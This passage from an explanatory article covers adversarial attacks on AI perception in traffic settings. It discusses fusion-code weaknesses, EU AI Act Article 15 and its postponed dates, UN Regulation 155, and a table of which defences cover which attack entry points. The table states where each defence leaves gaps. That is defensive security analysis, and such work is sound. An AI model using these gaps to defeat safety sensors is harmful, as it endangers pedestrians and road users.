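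The code that combines the results needs testing too. In the deployed systems that Evtimov and colleagues attacked, the weaknesses often lay in how ordinary code combined several models' outputs, and making each model more accurate wouldn't have fixed them. They also found that even attackers with complete knowledge seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so acting on the first few contradictions can make an attack much harder. The sensors also need to be independent, because a radar connected to the same roadside computer offers little protection from someone who has taken over that computer.

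### Article 15 and Regulation 155

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to protect against deliberate and accidental changes to the input but lets them choose the defences. The systems must be accurate enough for their purpose, withstand errors and faults, and resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the European Commission's *Article 15* lists alongside poisoning and breaches of confidentiality. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also separates adversarial causes of unexpected output from natural ones, such as data that differ from the training set.

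These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 15 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Annex III includes safety components for managing road traffic, so a European version of the crossing would probably have to comply in 2027.

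Article 15 sets no perturbation budget and no minimum robust accuracy. Technical standards should eventually give developers more precise guidance, and a system that meets them will count as complying with the corresponding duties. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated that month).

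Cars come mainly under vehicle law. UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to get its cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes for finding and treating risks, certified. Auditors examine those processes and interview the staff responsible for them, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. In the EU, the rule has applied to new types of car, van, lorry and bus since July 6, 2022 and to existing types since July 7, 2024. An annex lists threats and matching countermeasures, and a 2024 amendment improved its explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2021).

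A manufacturer therefore has to show that it manages the risk of a false sensor signal, but an audit of its processes doesn't measure how often the car's detector would miss a pedestrian. The regulation covers vehicles, not the roadside camera.

### Coverage by entry point

The table assumes that each defence works as designed and that the attacker knows about it. "Model hardening" means adversarial training and randomised smoothing.

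| Entry point | Model hardening | Signed video | Shielding and dark-pixel alarm | Virtual-camera check | Independent second sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | Small changes only | No: the camera signs the false scene | No | No | Yes, unless the scene fools both |
| The sensor | Small changes only | No: the camera signs the false reading | Radio interference, but not light | No | Yes, unless the attacker disturbs both |
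| The link or driver | Small changes only | No, if the change comes before signing | No | Some imitation cameras, but not overwritten pictures | Yes |
| The network | Small changes only | Altered frames, but not delays or losses | No | No | Yes, on a separate connection |
| The array handed to the model | Small changes only | No: the software has already checked the signature | No | No | Only if another computer handles it |
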